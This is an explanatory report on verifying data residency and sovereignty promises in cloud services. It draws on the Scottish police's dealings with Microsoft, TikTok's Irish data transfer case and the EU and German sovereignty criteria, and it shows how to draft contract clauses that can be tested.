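# Verifying Where Data and AI Models Run in Sovereign Cloud Services

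## What a sovereign cloud promises

A cloud service rents out computers, storage and software over a network. The operator is the company that runs the service, along with its staff and subcontractors. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service sold with the operator's promise, under the law of a named state or bloc, that data and AI models will stay in the territory, that outsiders cannot read them, and that nobody abroad can switch the service off. Much of the demand comes from Europe, where three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the market, according to a European Commission figure cited in Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

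The word "sovereign" has no settled meaning, as Mustafa Isik of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, acknowledges in Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored article. Isik treats staff access as part of "data sovereignty" and uses "operational sovereignty" mainly for surviving disruption. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) instead uses operational sovereignty to mean that people under local jurisdiction administer the service. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" at least 72 times without a definition, according to Electron Libre's *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions*. Buyers do better to ignore the label and ask about each promise separately.

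### Three promises that can come apart

The location promise, which sellers usually call data residency, covers the territory where the data are stored and sometimes also where they are processed. The access promise covers who can read the data, whether the operator's own engineers, a foreign court acting through the operator, or an intruder. The continuity promise rules out a kill switch, meaning any way for a party outside the territory to stop or degrade the service, even if it wasn't built for that purpose. An expired licence or a failed login server abroad can act as a kill switch. The term "kill switch" reached diplomacy in 2026, when, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, the US Secretary of State sent out talking points against it after Washington's efforts to control AI companies' models caused a backlash abroad.

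Suppose a hospital in Munich keeps its patient records in an American operator's ordinary region in Frankfurt, a region being a cluster of data centres in one area. The disks are in Germany, so the location promise holds, but continuity is less certain. Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* describes all ordinary AWS regions as dependent on a control plane in the United States, the only place where the service that decides who may log in exists. (The control plane is the systems that create, configure, update, authorise and bill cloud resources, as distinct from the machines that hold the customer's data.) AWS's *Design approach* describes less dependence, with regions isolated from one another except for a few functions such as billing and account management. Under either description, the hospital depends on systems outside Germany.

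Suppose the hospital encrypts its records before uploading them and keeps the keys itself. If the operator copies the files to Virginia, it breaks the location promise, but nobody there can read the records. If the hospital instead keeps everything on site, on a rack with no outside connection that the operator's technicians service, nobody abroad can turn the rack off. However, a technician with administrator rights could still read the unencrypted records at the console, so the access promise fails while the location and continuity promises hold.

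The promises can also conflict. In 2026 drone strikes hit or landed near AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and badly impaired two of the company's zones in the UAE. Stark and Wilkie (2026), in *Sovereign 2.0*, use the incident to argue that recovery depends partly on who has the authority to reroute traffic or relax a policy when the local site fails. A customer with a strict duty to keep data in the country may have nowhere else to move them, so strict residency can weaken the guarantee of continuity.

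### The parts of a service

"Your data stay in the EU" may describe every part of a cloud service or only the disks. The usual gaps are these.

| Part | What it does | How a promise can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Holds files and databases | Sellers nearly always cover it, sometimes alone |
| Processing | Computes on the data, normally after decrypting them | Work may overflow to machines in another country |
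| Backups | Keep copies for recovery | The safest second site may lie across a border |
| Telemetry | Sends logs and performance figures to the operator | Logs can contain names, addresses and file titles |
| Support | Lets engineers diagnose and repair faults | An engineer abroad opens a session on a local machine |
| Identity | Checks who is logging in and what they may do | If it fails, users lose access to healthy machines |
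| Control plane | Creates, changes, updates and deletes resources | A command from abroad can halt a local server |
| AI endpoints | Take in a prompt and return a model's answer | The prompt travels to wherever the model runs |

Stark and Wilkie, of the University of Technology Sydney and the consultancy Accenture, single out telemetry, identity, support and AI services as the areas where sovereignty is still lost when data is stored locally. With AI services, prompts leave local control, and so may embeddings (the strings of numbers into which a model converts text) and other intermediate results.

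AWS's description of its European Sovereign Cloud makes fine distinctions between kinds of data. If a customer stores photographs in a folder, the photographs are "customer content", while the folder's name, the image names, the permissions and the labels are "customer-created metadata". AWS promises to keep both in the EU unless the customer decides otherwise. Operational data, such as internal system metrics, may leave the EU because AWS's global teams use them for capacity planning, performance monitoring and security. A few services, such as the one that sends notifications to end users, need to transfer data to work, and AWS promises to disclose the outside firms involved. These commitments are more candid than most and specific enough to audit, and an auditor could ask for a sample of the operational data.

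A promise about location may cover the whole EU or a single country. Microsoft announced end-to-end AI data processing in Europe as part of its EU Data Boundary, and in the same announcement extended in-country processing for its Copilot assistant to 15 countries. A German agency that needs its prompts to stay in Germany should ask about the in-country option, since a prompt kept within the EU could still be processed in another member state.

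### How American law reaches data abroad

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are stored inside or outside the United States. Congress passed this requirement, now section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, after a case in which Microsoft refused to hand over emails that it stored in Ireland. In 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft and held that American warrants for stored communications applied only to data inside the United States. In practice, a prosecutor obtains a warrant from an American judge and serves it on the company, whose staff then retrieve the data from wherever they are stored. The Justice Department maintains that the act only put into writing the law as it had stood before 2016 and gave American courts power over no additional companies.

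The power has limits that European sales literature often omits. The legal scholars Swire and Daskal list them in a set of answers for non-American readers. The court needs jurisdiction over the company. Before ordering disclosure of the content of communications, a judge must find probable cause that a crime took place and that the data will be evidence of it. The provider can challenge the order in court. The Act serves criminal investigations only; intelligence agencies act under other statutes, which a buyer worried about spying has to examine separately. The power also does not extend to a European company that operates exclusively outside the United States.

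The hard case in between is a European subsidiary that holds the data but has an American parent. Swire and Daskal describe the American case law on whether a parent "controls" such data as highly dependent on the facts, so a company chart alone cannot settle the question. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the company can respond to a request only where it has the technical ability to access the data. AWS also reports that since 2020 it has disclosed no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figure is AWS's own, and past disclosures do not limit what a court may order in the future.

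Washington is defending the law. On 23 November 2026, Rubio instructed diplomats by cable to contest foreign rules that could shut American providers out of government contracts, and to raise the matter by 19 December, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026).

### What is on sale in late 2026

The mildest form of sovereign cloud is an ordinary cloud region with extra controls. Google's product page, *Sovereign Cloud*, describes a "Data Boundary" on its public cloud, with software policies that restrict where data go, logs of administrators' access, and limits on which staff may connect from which region. Google also offers external key management, which keeps encryption keys in a system that the cloud operator does not run. Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control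 concerns grow*, reports a similar option from Microsoft, whose customers can now keep their root keys in hardware on their own premises or with a trusted third party. These measures address location and access, but they do little for continuity because the operator still runs the control plane.

AWS has gone further and built a separate cloud, the European Sovereign Cloud, in the German state of Brandenburg. It has its own accounts, billing and identity systems, so existing AWS logins do not work there. German subsidiaries set up for the purpose own the infrastructure and employ the staff. Only EU residents working in the EU run day-to-day operations, and AWS is gradually restricting this work to EU citizens. At least two of the five advisory board members have no tie to Amazon. For continuity, staff in the EU have their own access to a copy of the source code, and the service can run indefinitely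 without contact with other regions, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*. AWS's global teams still develop the software, and Amazon owns the subsidiaries. The Cloud Security Alliance says the new cloud has no ties to the United States "beyond corporate ownership", but ownership is the deciding factor under the CLOUD Act.

A partner-run cloud tries to cut that tie by handing operations to a local company. In France the operator is S3NS, a standalone French entity that came out of a collaboration between Google and the defence group Thales. Google supplies the technology, so access depends on both S3NS's staff and what Google's software does. Google says that this type of service, which it calls Dedicated, can run for up to 12 months after losing its connection to Google, which is a long time for an outage but a short one for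 a trade war. The limit also implies that the partner eventually needs something from Google, presumably updates.

Some customers want a cloud with no outside connection. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that runs on the customer's premises, cut off from the public internet. Google says it can neither reach this system nor shut it down remotely. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could bring its office software and AI models into fully disconnected environments. Disconnected services are the strongest offer on continuity, but Google's claim covers only remote action, and a seller can still withhold updates or spare parts. Local staff must also do the maintenance that the operator would otherwise do remotely, so the customer relies more on their trustworthiness.

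The last type of provider is both locally owned and locally run, and it offers the clearest protection from foreign warrants. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, the proposed EU act would reserve its two highest assurance levels for services that meet criteria of this kind. Local ownership does not remove all exposure to the United States, however. The CLOUD Act, as AWS points out, applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence there, so a European firm that opens an American branch may become subject to American courts. Most such firms also buy their processors from American companies.

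### Four kinds of evidence

A buyer can get four kinds of evidence that an operator is keeping these promises. Each leaves the buyer trusting someone.

Most buyers start with a contract. AWS attaches an addendum on residency, governance and legal requests to every account in its European cloud, and it states in its general terms that "there are no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" for reading customer content on its main computing service. The buyer can bring a claim for breach but cannot see the machines, so the contract is useful only if the operator notices and admits its own failures. The operator may also be barred from disclosing a legal request, because American courts can order secrecy where, for example, notice would endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. AWS promises to seek a waiver in such cases, but the court can refuse. It also matters which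 company signs the contract. EU customers of the European Sovereign Cloud contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg, while another Amazon company, in Germany, owns the machines.

In an audit, a third party inspects the operator's system. The buyer has to trust the auditor's skill and independence, and also that the operator showed the auditor the real system and did not change it afterwards. The standard matters as much as the inspection. AWS wrote its own framework of sovereignty controls for its European cloud and engages an independent auditor to check the cloud against it, which can establish that AWS meets its own standard. The audit's scope matters too. The British security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro, the hardware and software on which AWS runs customers' virtual machines, and found no gaps "as a matter of design". This is useful evidence about Nitro's design, but weaker evidence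 about a particular server in Brandenburg at a given time.

Measuring from outside depends less on the operator's goodwill. A customer can time how long a machine takes to answer and, because no signal travels faster than light, calculate the farthest away it could be. With the operator's agreement, the customer can also cut the service's links to the outside world and see what stops working. The customer still has to trust the measuring equipment, the stated positions of the machines that do the timing, and the easily overlooked assumption that the machine that answers is the one that holds the data. Timing also cannot reveal a second copy, because a server in Frankfurt replies just as fast if the hospital's records are also in Virginia.

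Cryptographic proof lets a customer check what software is running with almost no need to trust the operator. The main example is remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of the software it has loaded and a distant customer checks the signature. The customer must instead trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the signing keys, and whoever inspected the software and decided it was safe. This is a little awkward for a buyer worried only about American jurisdiction, since Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. The signature also doesn't show where the chip is, because a genuine chip running the approved software produces an equally valid statement in Frankfurt or in Virginia.

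## How data residency guarantees have failed

Two recent cases show how a promise about the location of data can fail. In Scotland, police bodies learned that Microsoft's promise to keep data in the UK covered much less than they had assumed. In Ireland, TikTok told the data protection regulator for more than three years that it stored no European users' data in China, and then discovered that it did. TikTok is a social network, not a cloud provider, but its case is relevant because even a regulator with legal powers of investigation didn't find the storage.

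### The Scottish police and Microsoft

The Scottish Government hired Axon, a maker of body-worn cameras, to supply the Digital Evidence Sharing Capability (DESC), a system that police, prosecutors and courts use to share evidence. Axon hosts DESC on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which makes Microsoft a sub-processor, a subcontractor that handles personal data on the main contractor's behalf. Separately, Police Scotland and the Scottish Police Authority, which oversees it, planned to move office work to Microsoft 365, an online email and document service. Part 3 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 covers personal data that police handle for law enforcement and strictly limits sending it abroad.

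The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, at first understood that the DESC pilot would not send data out of the country. In an email on 20 January 2023, four days before the pilot was to start using real people's data, the ICO summed up its meetings with Police Scotland by writing that "there will be no international transfers involved in the provision of technical services". This wording comes from a later information request to the ICO that quoted the email.

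Lindsey Davie, who leads information management at the Scottish Police Authority, met Microsoft's lawyers that April. In emails that the Authority later released under freedom-of-information law (Scottish Police Authority, 2024), Davie told the ICO that the lawyers had made "a tacit admission that data can go outside the UK". The lawyers described Microsoft's technical support as "follow the sun", meaning that faults are handled by engineers wherever in the world it is working hours. They also said many other public bodies were handling law enforcement data on Azure with no issues.

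Microsoft set out its terms in an email on 21 November 2023, which the Scottish Police Authority (2024) published the following May. For Azure's core services, Microsoft promised to store customer data "at rest" in the territory that the customer had chosen. This covered data stored on a disk, but not processing or support. Microsoft would still have kept this promise if a recorded interview stayed on a disk in London while software in another country transcribed it.

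Microsoft also said that it would not store or process data outside the chosen territory without the customer's authorisation, but it counted acceptance of its standard data processing agreement as that authorisation. Davie called this the "real sticking point" and told the ICO that it didn't comply with Part 3. Microsoft had already ruled out asking for consent case by case, saying this would be "impossible to operationalise". That is probably true of a service on this scale, where software constantly moves data. But a customer who consents to every transfer by signing up cannot refuse a particular one, and never learns which transfers took place.

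The promise about storage also had exceptions. Some Azure services are "non-regional", so the customer may be unable to choose where they run, and Microsoft may keep their backups elsewhere. Preview and test versions of services typically store data in the United States. Azure Serial Console, a text connection that administrators use to repair a virtual machine, can send commands and responses out of the territory, so an engineer who opens an error log through it could send lines of that log abroad.

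In December 2023 Chris Perry, Police Scotland's chief technology officer, compared the exceptions with the services that the force planned to use and found that none of the excepted services would handle personal or law enforcement data. Perry also barred several of them from future projects, including two AI services, Azure Machine Learning and Language Understanding. Forces in England and Wales may have been less careful, since they use several of the services on the list, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admits no guarantee of sovereignty for UK policing data*.

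The Authority's persistence won a better contract. Microsoft offered an amendment to store and process Azure data in the UK, apart from listed exceptions such as non-regional services and customer-authorised remote access. It also offered to confirm in writing that its staff abroad might operate the UK systems remotely but would not access customer data without authorisation. In January 2024 it agreed to the changes the Authority wanted, but only for the Scottish police bodies and Axon. When Davie suggested extending them to all customers, Microsoft replied that nobody else had asked.

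Microsoft later told Computer Weekly that it had made no contractual commitment that changed how Azure ran. If so, the amendment only wrote down existing practice, and Microsoft probably treated other customers' data in much the same way. But those customers had no contractual right to that treatment, so Microsoft could have changed it without breaking a promise to them.

Microsoft told the Scottish Police Authority that it could not guarantee data sovereignty for Microsoft 365 at all. In April 2025 the Authority reported that Microsoft also could not produce a list of sub-processors for each customer, because of the service's "dynamic nature", and referred customers to a general list on its website (Scottish Police Authority, 2025). Microsoft representatives told the French Senate much the same about European data sovereignty in June 2025.

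### Remote access from 105 countries

Much of this correspondence came out through information requests by Owen Sayers, an independent security consultant with more than 20 years' experience of national police systems. He then went through Microsoft's documentation to work out which countries were involved, and Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hides key data flow information in plain sight* reported his findings.

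The pages to which Microsoft directed Police Scotland suggested that data might go to as many as 34 countries. Sayers filtered the same documentation site by the word "personnel" and found another page, but could find no link to it from that section's index. It listed the places from which Microsoft's employees and contract staff can access customer data remotely. Combining this page with Microsoft's other lists, Sayers counted 105 countries and 148 sub-processors. Around 70 of the countries on one list, from November 2024, had no UK or European adequacy decision for law enforcement data, a formal finding that a country protects such data well enough.

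Microsoft did not contest the figures. Its spokesperson repeated an earlier statement that the company complies with all laws and regulations that apply to its services. The Authority said it knew about all the locations and their risks, although Computer Weekly found no sign of this in the documents released by then.

The figure of 105 is an upper limit that counts the countries from which somebody could connect. Sayers did not show that anyone there had opened a British police record, and the Authority wasn't using Microsoft 365 in the cloud at the time. But Microsoft had declined to give a smaller number, and without one a customer has to plan for all 105. Sayers also raised a problem with deletion. If Microsoft can't tell a customer who might hold copies of its data, it is hard to see how it can guarantee that every copy has been deleted when the customer asks.

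Bill McCluggage, a former director of IT strategy at the UK's Cabinet Office, argued that Microsoft could use existing technology to keep storage and processing in one territory but chooses not to. His claim is plausible, but support is harder to confine, because a company that offers it around the clock must either keep a night shift in the UK or let someone connect from abroad.

### What the UK regulator allows

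The ICO does not think any of this makes the services unlawful. It says police may use cloud providers that process data outside the UK if appropriate protections are in place. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner, explained how in a letter of 2 April 2024, which the Scottish Police Authority released along with Microsoft's terms. A force that signs with a UK company makes no international transfer itself, but the company will transfer data to its global network of sub-processors. The force must ensure that the company uses overseas sub-processors only with the force's authorisation. It must also be satisfied that contracts further down the chain contain legal safeguards, such as the ICO's standard transfer agreement, unless the destination country has an adequacy decision. According to a second letter, organisations need not stop using cloud services because of the CLOUD Act.

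Sayers reads the same law far more strictly. On that reading, all processing and support must happen inside the UK, and any transfer abroad needs a specific instruction from the police. The ICO's reading matters more in practice because the ICO enforces the act. But the ICO said that its advice neither approved DESC nor gave assurance that the system complied with the law.

The Authority tested the ICO's position a year later by submitting its risk assessment for Microsoft 365. In its reply of 15 May 2025, which the Scottish Police Authority (2025) released that July, the ICO said that the assessment lacked the detail needed to judge whether the plan would be lawful and barely examined the security measures that Microsoft offers. The ICO added that the police don't have to eliminate the risks, as long as they reduce them to an acceptable level.

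The ICO told the Authority that if it could not identify the specific sub-processors, it should assume that Microsoft would use every one on its list and put safeguards in place accordingly. According to the same letter, Microsoft had refused to name the specific countries or hand over its transfer agreements, citing confidentiality. The police have a legal duty to satisfy themselves that these contracts contain safeguards, but Microsoft won't let them read the contracts.

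The Authority had decided in spring 2024 not to join DESC itself. Police Scotland was still planning its move to Microsoft 365 when Computer Weekly published Sayers's count.

### The same question to other public bodies

In March 2025 the Authority and other public bodies received an information request asking in which countries Microsoft can or does process their data. The requester explicitly asked them to count administration and support from abroad as processing. The Authority's answer included Microsoft's list of sub-processors, but other bodies answered a narrower question.

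Disclosure Scotland, which carries out criminal record checks, replied that an outside supplier ran its finance system on Azure using only UK-based infrastructure in two data centres (Scottish Government, *Microsoft Cloud service processing queries*, 2025). This may be accurate, but the reply does not include the location of the people who can log in to that infrastructure.

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary (2025), which guards Britain's civil nuclear sites, gave a location for each Microsoft service it used. Its email, file storage, Teams and AI assistant were all in the UK, but Exchange Online Protection, which screens email for spam and malicious files, was in the EU. The force noted that the filter did not store its data, but a filter has to examine messages before passing them on, so the force's mail presumably goes through the EU. An auditor who checked only where mailboxes were stored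 would have reported that the force's email was in the UK.

### TikTok's data in China

The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises TikTok's handling of European users' data because the company has its main EU establishment in Ireland. In September 2021, the commission opened an inquiry into transfers of that data to China. TikTok said it kept the data on servers in Singapore and the United States, and that ByteDance group staff in China only had remote access to it.

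Remote access was enough to trigger requirements under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When an employee in Beijing opens a record stored in Singapore, a computer in China processes that record. As the Data Protection Commission (2025) explained in a summary of its decision, TikTok therefore had to show that the data enjoyed protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. TikTok's own assessment found that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law, fell short of that standard. The company argued that this did not matter because the Chinese authorities had no legal power to demand data stored outside China. Much of its defence therefore depended on where the data were stored.

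The Data Protection Commission's full decision, *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), gives the dates. On 19 February 2025, TikTok's Irish company learned of an issue that had caused some European data to be stored on servers in China. Two days later the Commission sent its draft decision to the other European regulators, who had four weeks to object. On 14 March TikTok asked the Commission to withdraw the draft. On 21 March, the last day for objections, TikTok told the Commission that some of its earlier statements would need correcting, but gave no details. It moved the data to Singapore the same day, and on 26 March it permanently deleted the data in China.

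On 9 April, the Commission learned what had happened, seven weeks after TikTok's Irish company did. TikTok later added that the data had been on two types of database, and said that the problem had arisen in "limited cases" and that it had investigated promptly. By then, the Commission could no longer examine the databases in China with the records still in them. The commissioners expressed "deep concern" and said that the inaccurate information had prevented them from investigating all of TikTok's transfers.

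Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million. It imposed €485 million for transferring data to China without verifying and demonstrating adequate protection, and €45 million for failing to inform users, because the October 2021 privacy policy did not name China or mention remote access (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The Commission also gave TikTok six months to bring its processing into line with the law or suspend the transfers. The decision covered remote access to the data from China but not storage there. The Commission opened a second inquiry into that storage in July 2025 (Data Protection Commission, *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers*, 2025).

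TikTok appealed, and in June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the findings that it had broken the law. The court rejected TikTok's argument that a company need only satisfy itself that the data are safe abroad, according to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The company must be able to demonstrate that the data are protected, and a regulator can find against it by identifying a gap in its assessment, without studying the foreign country's laws itself. A European organisation that lets a cloud operator's staff access personal data from abroad could face the same demand.

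The court, however, sent the corrective orders back for reconsideration because it found that the Commission had wrongly refused to consider a late expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why TikTok's newer privacy measures did not justify a different order. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that TikTok can therefore continue the transfers for now, and that the fine still stands. McCann FitzGerald, another law firm, reported more specifically in its note *DPC Annual Report 2025* that the court confirmed the Commission's right to impose fines but left the amount for a further judgment.

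### Causes and earlier checks

The failures fall into five types, and each type needs a different check.

| Cause | Example | How it came to light | Check that could have caught it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Microsoft's promise for Azure covered data "at rest" | The Authority questioned Microsoft, then released the answers | Ask separately about storage, processing and support |
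| Listed exception | Serial Console, preview versions, non-regional backups | Microsoft listed them when the Authority pressed it | Compare the exceptions with the services in use |
| Remote access | Microsoft staff in up to 105 countries; ByteDance staff in China | Sayers searched Microsoft's website; TikTok told the regulator | Inspect logs that record where each session came from |
| Engineering error | European users' data on servers in China | TikTok found the data itself | Search the foreign databases for European records |
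| Untrue statement | TikTok's denial that it stored data in China | TikTok corrected it | Have an independent inspector test the statement |

Asking about each part of the service takes very little effort, and even a refusal to answer is useful. The Scottish police learned a good deal from Microsoft's unwillingness to name countries. The question has to define its terms, as the March 2025 request did, and somebody has to check that the answer covers all of it.

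A comparison of a provider's data residency exceptions with the services a customer uses goes out of date. Perry's review covered the services that Police Scotland planned to use in December 2023. Microsoft can update its pages on data locations, though it undertakes not to add exceptions for existing services in general release. A developer switching on a preview feature is a more likely problem. Perry's solution was to check every new service before it went live. A customer can also set its account to block services listed as exceptions automatically.

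Measuring a machine's location can't detect remote access, because a machine in London still answers from London when someone logs in from elsewhere. Session logs would reveal the access, but the operator usually produces them, so the customer has to trust that they're complete. The Scottish police could at least have asked for the list of staff locations before starting the pilot.

The storage in China is the hardest of these failures to detect from outside. An inspector could have visited the servers in Singapore, found every European record in its proper place, and learned nothing about copies elsewhere. Inspectors can find a stray copy only by looking where the data shouldn't be. They could create dummy European accounts with distinctive names and search the databases in China for those names, but they would need access to the databases and could miss copies that software had scrambled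 or summarised on the way. The label "engineering error" may also be too kind, since it rests on TikTok's account of an "issue", and the second inquiry could reach a different conclusion.

If TikTok's account is right, the people who told the Commission that there was no storage in China believed it for most of the inquiry, so a signed declaration from a senior manager would have been just as wrong. The Commission needed something it could test, such as an inventory of every database the group runs, with locations, from which its own technicians could pick a sample. A buyer can ask a cloud operator for the same thing. The contract can also require the operator to report a misplaced copy within days and to preserve a record of it for an inspector before deleting anything.

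## Writing the promise as criteria that can be tested

The Scottish police learned what Microsoft's promise left out only after months of correspondence. Before signing, a buyer can avoid some of that trouble by wording the promise so that a specific observation would show the operator had broken it. "Data stay in Europe" is too vague for that. A testable clause specifies the kind of data, the operation, the place, the exceptions, the evidence and how often somebody checks.

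### Rewriting one clause

The hospital in Munich now has an offer that promises "your data stay in Europe", and it first has to decide which data that means. C3A, a German catalogue of criteria for cloud services, separates customer data, account data, derived data and provider data, according to arc42's *C3A*, a summary by a software-architecture project. The patient records are customer data. Account data would include the doctors' names and logins. Derived data are traces of the doctors' work, such as a log entry showing that a psychiatrist opened a certain file at midnight. Provider data are the operator's own records. A seller who promises to keep "your data" in Europe may mean only customer data.

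"Stay" may cover only storage, so the hospital should also list processing, copying and remote access. "Europe" may or may not include London and Zurich, and even the European Commission has been inconsistent about which countries it means. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), a set of criteria for cloud tenders, defines its data objective as control "within the EU". The same sentence in the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* (June 2026) has "EU/EEA", which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

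Exceptions need the most care, since Microsoft counted a customer's acceptance of its standard terms as permission for transfers. The hospital should also settle whether encrypted copies count as patient data. Otherwise the seller could argue that an encrypted backup in Virginia doesn't. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would include encrypted data among the data that may not leave the EU without the customer's approval.

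The hospital might end up with this:

> The operator stores and processes patient records, their backups, staff account data and usage logs only at the addresses in Schedule A, all in Germany. Nobody outside Germany opens, copies or receives these data, encrypted or not. The hospital may approve an exception in writing, for one service, one country and at most 30 days. Signing this contract does not approve any exception. The operator sends the hospital its access logs every day, showing where each session came from, and gives five working days' notice of any change to Schedule A. Every three months the hospital picks 20 records at random, and within two working days the operator shows which machines hold each record and its backups. An independent auditor visits the addresses in Schedule A once a year.

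If the log shows a session from Dublin that the hospital never approved, the operator has broken the contract, and nobody needs to argue about the meaning of "stay". The quarterly sample takes little work and can catch misplaced backups. If 5% of the records had a copy in the wrong place, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 18% for one sample and 55% over a year.

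The sample finds only copies listed in the operator's own inventory, so it would have missed databases like TikTok's in China if the company's inventory had left them out. An operator whose night shift works in another country will either refuse the clause's second sentence or charge for German night staff, and the hospital may decide to accept support from elsewhere in the EU.

### The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

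Few hospitals have the lawyers to write dozens of such clauses, so a ready-made list is attractive. The Commission wrote one in October 2025 for a tender to supply cloud services to the EU's own institutions. The Commission assesses each bid against eight objectives. The strategic objective covers who owns and directs the provider, and the legal objective covers the provider's exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act. The data and AI objective covers who controls the encryption keys and where processing takes place. The operational objective covers whether Europeans can run the service without the foreign vendor. The supply chain objective covers where the hardware and software come from, and the technology objective covers open standards and open code. The seventh objective is security and compliance, and the eighth is environmental sustainability.

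For every objective, the evaluators assign a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL):

- **SEAL-0**: non-EU parties have exclusive control, under non-EU law.
- **SEAL-1**: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU parties still have exclusive control.
- **SEAL-2**: EU law applies and buyers can enforce it, but material dependencies remain and non-EU parties have indirect control.
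- **SEAL-3**: non-EU parties have only marginal control, and EU actors have meaningful but not full influence.
- **SEAL-4**: the EU has complete control, with no critical dependency outside it.

The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects any bid that falls below it on any of the eight objectives. A bid's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. Evaluators also calculate a Sovereignty Score, which they use only to rank the bids that reach the minimum level. For each objective, they divide the points the bid earned by the maximum available and multiply the result by a fixed weight, then add up the eight figures.

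A hypothetical tender shows how the two measures interact. Bid A comes from a European-owned company with excellent staff and software, but when its AI service is busy, it sends prompts to a data centre in Virginia run by an American company. The Commission's criteria call for storage and processing in Europe "with no fallback to third countries", so the evaluators give Bid A only SEAL-1 for data and AI. Bid B is mediocre throughout.

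| Objective | Weight | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | SEAL-3, 90% of points | SEAL-2, 60% |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | SEAL-3, 90% | SEAL-2, 60% |
| Data and AI | 10% | SEAL-1, 30% | SEAL-2, 60% |
| Operational | 15% | SEAL-3, 90% | SEAL-2, 60% |
| Supply chain | 20% | SEAL-3, 80% | SEAL-2, 50% |
| Technology | 15% | SEAL-3, 80% | SEAL-2, 60% |
| Security and compliance | 10% | SEAL-3, 90% | SEAL-2, 70% |
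| Environmental | 5% | SEAL-4, 100% | SEAL-2, 80% |
| **Result** | 100% | **SEAL-1, score 81** | **SEAL-2, score 60** |

If the buyer requires SEAL-2, it must reject Bid A even though Bid A scores 21 points higher. If Bid A's company switched off the overflow to Virginia and matched Bid B on data and AI, Bid A's score would rise to 84 and it would outrank Bid B.

The minimum level is a sensible rule, because without it a bidder that sent every prompt abroad would lose at most ten points out of a hundred. But the overall level hides differences between bids, so a buyer should read all eight levels. A bid that reaches SEAL-3 on seven objectives and SEAL-2 on the eighth gets the same label as Bid B. SEAL-2 is also weaker than its name, "data sovereignty", suggests. At this level, the Commission accepts on the strategic objective a service that would keep running after a break with its technology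 supplier but would get no more updates or security patches.

Buyers should also be careful about copying the Commission's scoring weights. The Commission gave legal exposure only 10%, partly because other rules in the same tender already covered it. A hospital that used the same weights without those rules would give too little weight to the CLOUD Act.

### What happened in the 180 million euro tender

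The European Commission awarded the €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2. They answered 43 questions, 19 of which applied separately to every technical layer, such as computing and storage. (The Commission's announcement gives the number of criteria as 48.) The evaluators worked from the bidders' answers, attached documents and published material. The method, as the Commission describes it, does not include visiting data centres or taking measurements.

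In its guidance, the Commission considers the framework instrumental in finding sovereign services, but admits that relying on bidders' own declarations "requires a significant effort" from the evaluators. It suggests standardising the questions and the evidence that bidders have to supply. That would make bids easier to compare, though the forms would still contain only what bidders choose to include.

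The Commission also concedes that SEAL-4 is not relevant today because European providers depend on foreign chips and other hardware. It suggests relaxing the level, at least temporarily.

### Germany's C3A

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published version 1.0 of its Criteria Enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A) on 27 April 2026. The BSI adopted six of the Commission's eight objectives and broke them down into numbered criteria that an auditor can check. It dropped environmental sustainability, which is outside its remit, and security, which its other publications cover. *Cloud Sovereignty Criteria in Europe* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, cites C3A as a sign that the Commission's approach has spread beyond a single tender.

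The location criterion, SOV-3-01, is close to the hospital's clause. Customers must be able to check where the provider stores and processes their data. The provider can then offer versions that keep the four kinds of data in the EU or in Germany, with the place specified for each kind. If it also operates elsewhere, customers must still be able to identify the location clearly. Staffing has similar tiers, according to *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, from the German technology news site heise online: in the basic version, everyone with physical or remote access to the provider's systems must be an EU citizen living in the EU, and in the stricter version they must live in Germany. Other criteria cover encryption keys, access logs and a yearly test of running without connections outside the EU.

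C3A is not binding in itself. Customers choose the criteria that suit their own risks, and a law or a tender can make them compulsory. Thomas Caspers, the BSI's vice president, says that C3A can become the benchmark for the federal administration.

C3A also assumes that the provider already meets C5:2026, the BSI's catalogue of security criteria. In an earlier edition, the *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, providers prove they meet the criteria through an independent audit under ISAE 3000, an international auditing standard. C5:2026 applies only from June 2027, according to KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services*, so a buyer who asks for C3A now should ask which edition of C5 the provider's auditor used.

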